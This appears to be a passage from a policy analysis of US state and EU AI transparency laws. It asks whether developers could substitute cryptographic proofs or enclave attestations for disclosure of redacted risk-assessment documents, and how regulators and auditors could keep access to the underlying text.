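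If regulators accepted proofs in place of passages for several years, the practice could also be hard to reverse. Developers could claim a reasonable expectation that the passages would stay secret, and a later law requiring their disclosure could face the same kind of challenge as AB 2013. A regulator could reduce this risk by stating from the start that it may demand the text at any time.

### What the laws allow

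None of these laws mentions zero-knowledge proofs or enclave attestations as evidence of compliance. The preamble to the EU's act refers to cryptographic methods for showing where content came from, but in the context of labeling AI-generated material. Illinois comes closest by requiring risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a developer can meet this formatting requirement without providing any proof.

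This silence leaves room for both arrangements. A developer could already attach a cryptographic commitment to a redacted report. But California and New York require only "summaries" of the results of risk assessments, without defining the word, and a developer could argue that a proof that its model passed is a summary. It probably isn't, because the laws separately require a summary of the assessments themselves, and a pass does not describe how the model was tested.

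In Illinois, a developer might also try to use a proof to keep documents from its auditor. The act lets the developer impose "security protocols" and gives an open-ended list of examples, so the developer could offer a sealed computer that returns only verdicts. But the act explicitly gives the auditor a right to the unredacted versions of published documents, which should defeat that argument at least for those documents. To see test records and other unpublished material, the auditor would have to show that access was reasonably necessary.

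New York could settle the question without a new law. Its office may consider additional publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, so it could ask developers to publish a cryptographic commitment with every redacted document, and it could state that a proof never replaces a required summary. The office may also consider having developers send it their frameworks. Requesting unredacted versions would restore some of the access that the earlier bill gave the attorney general.
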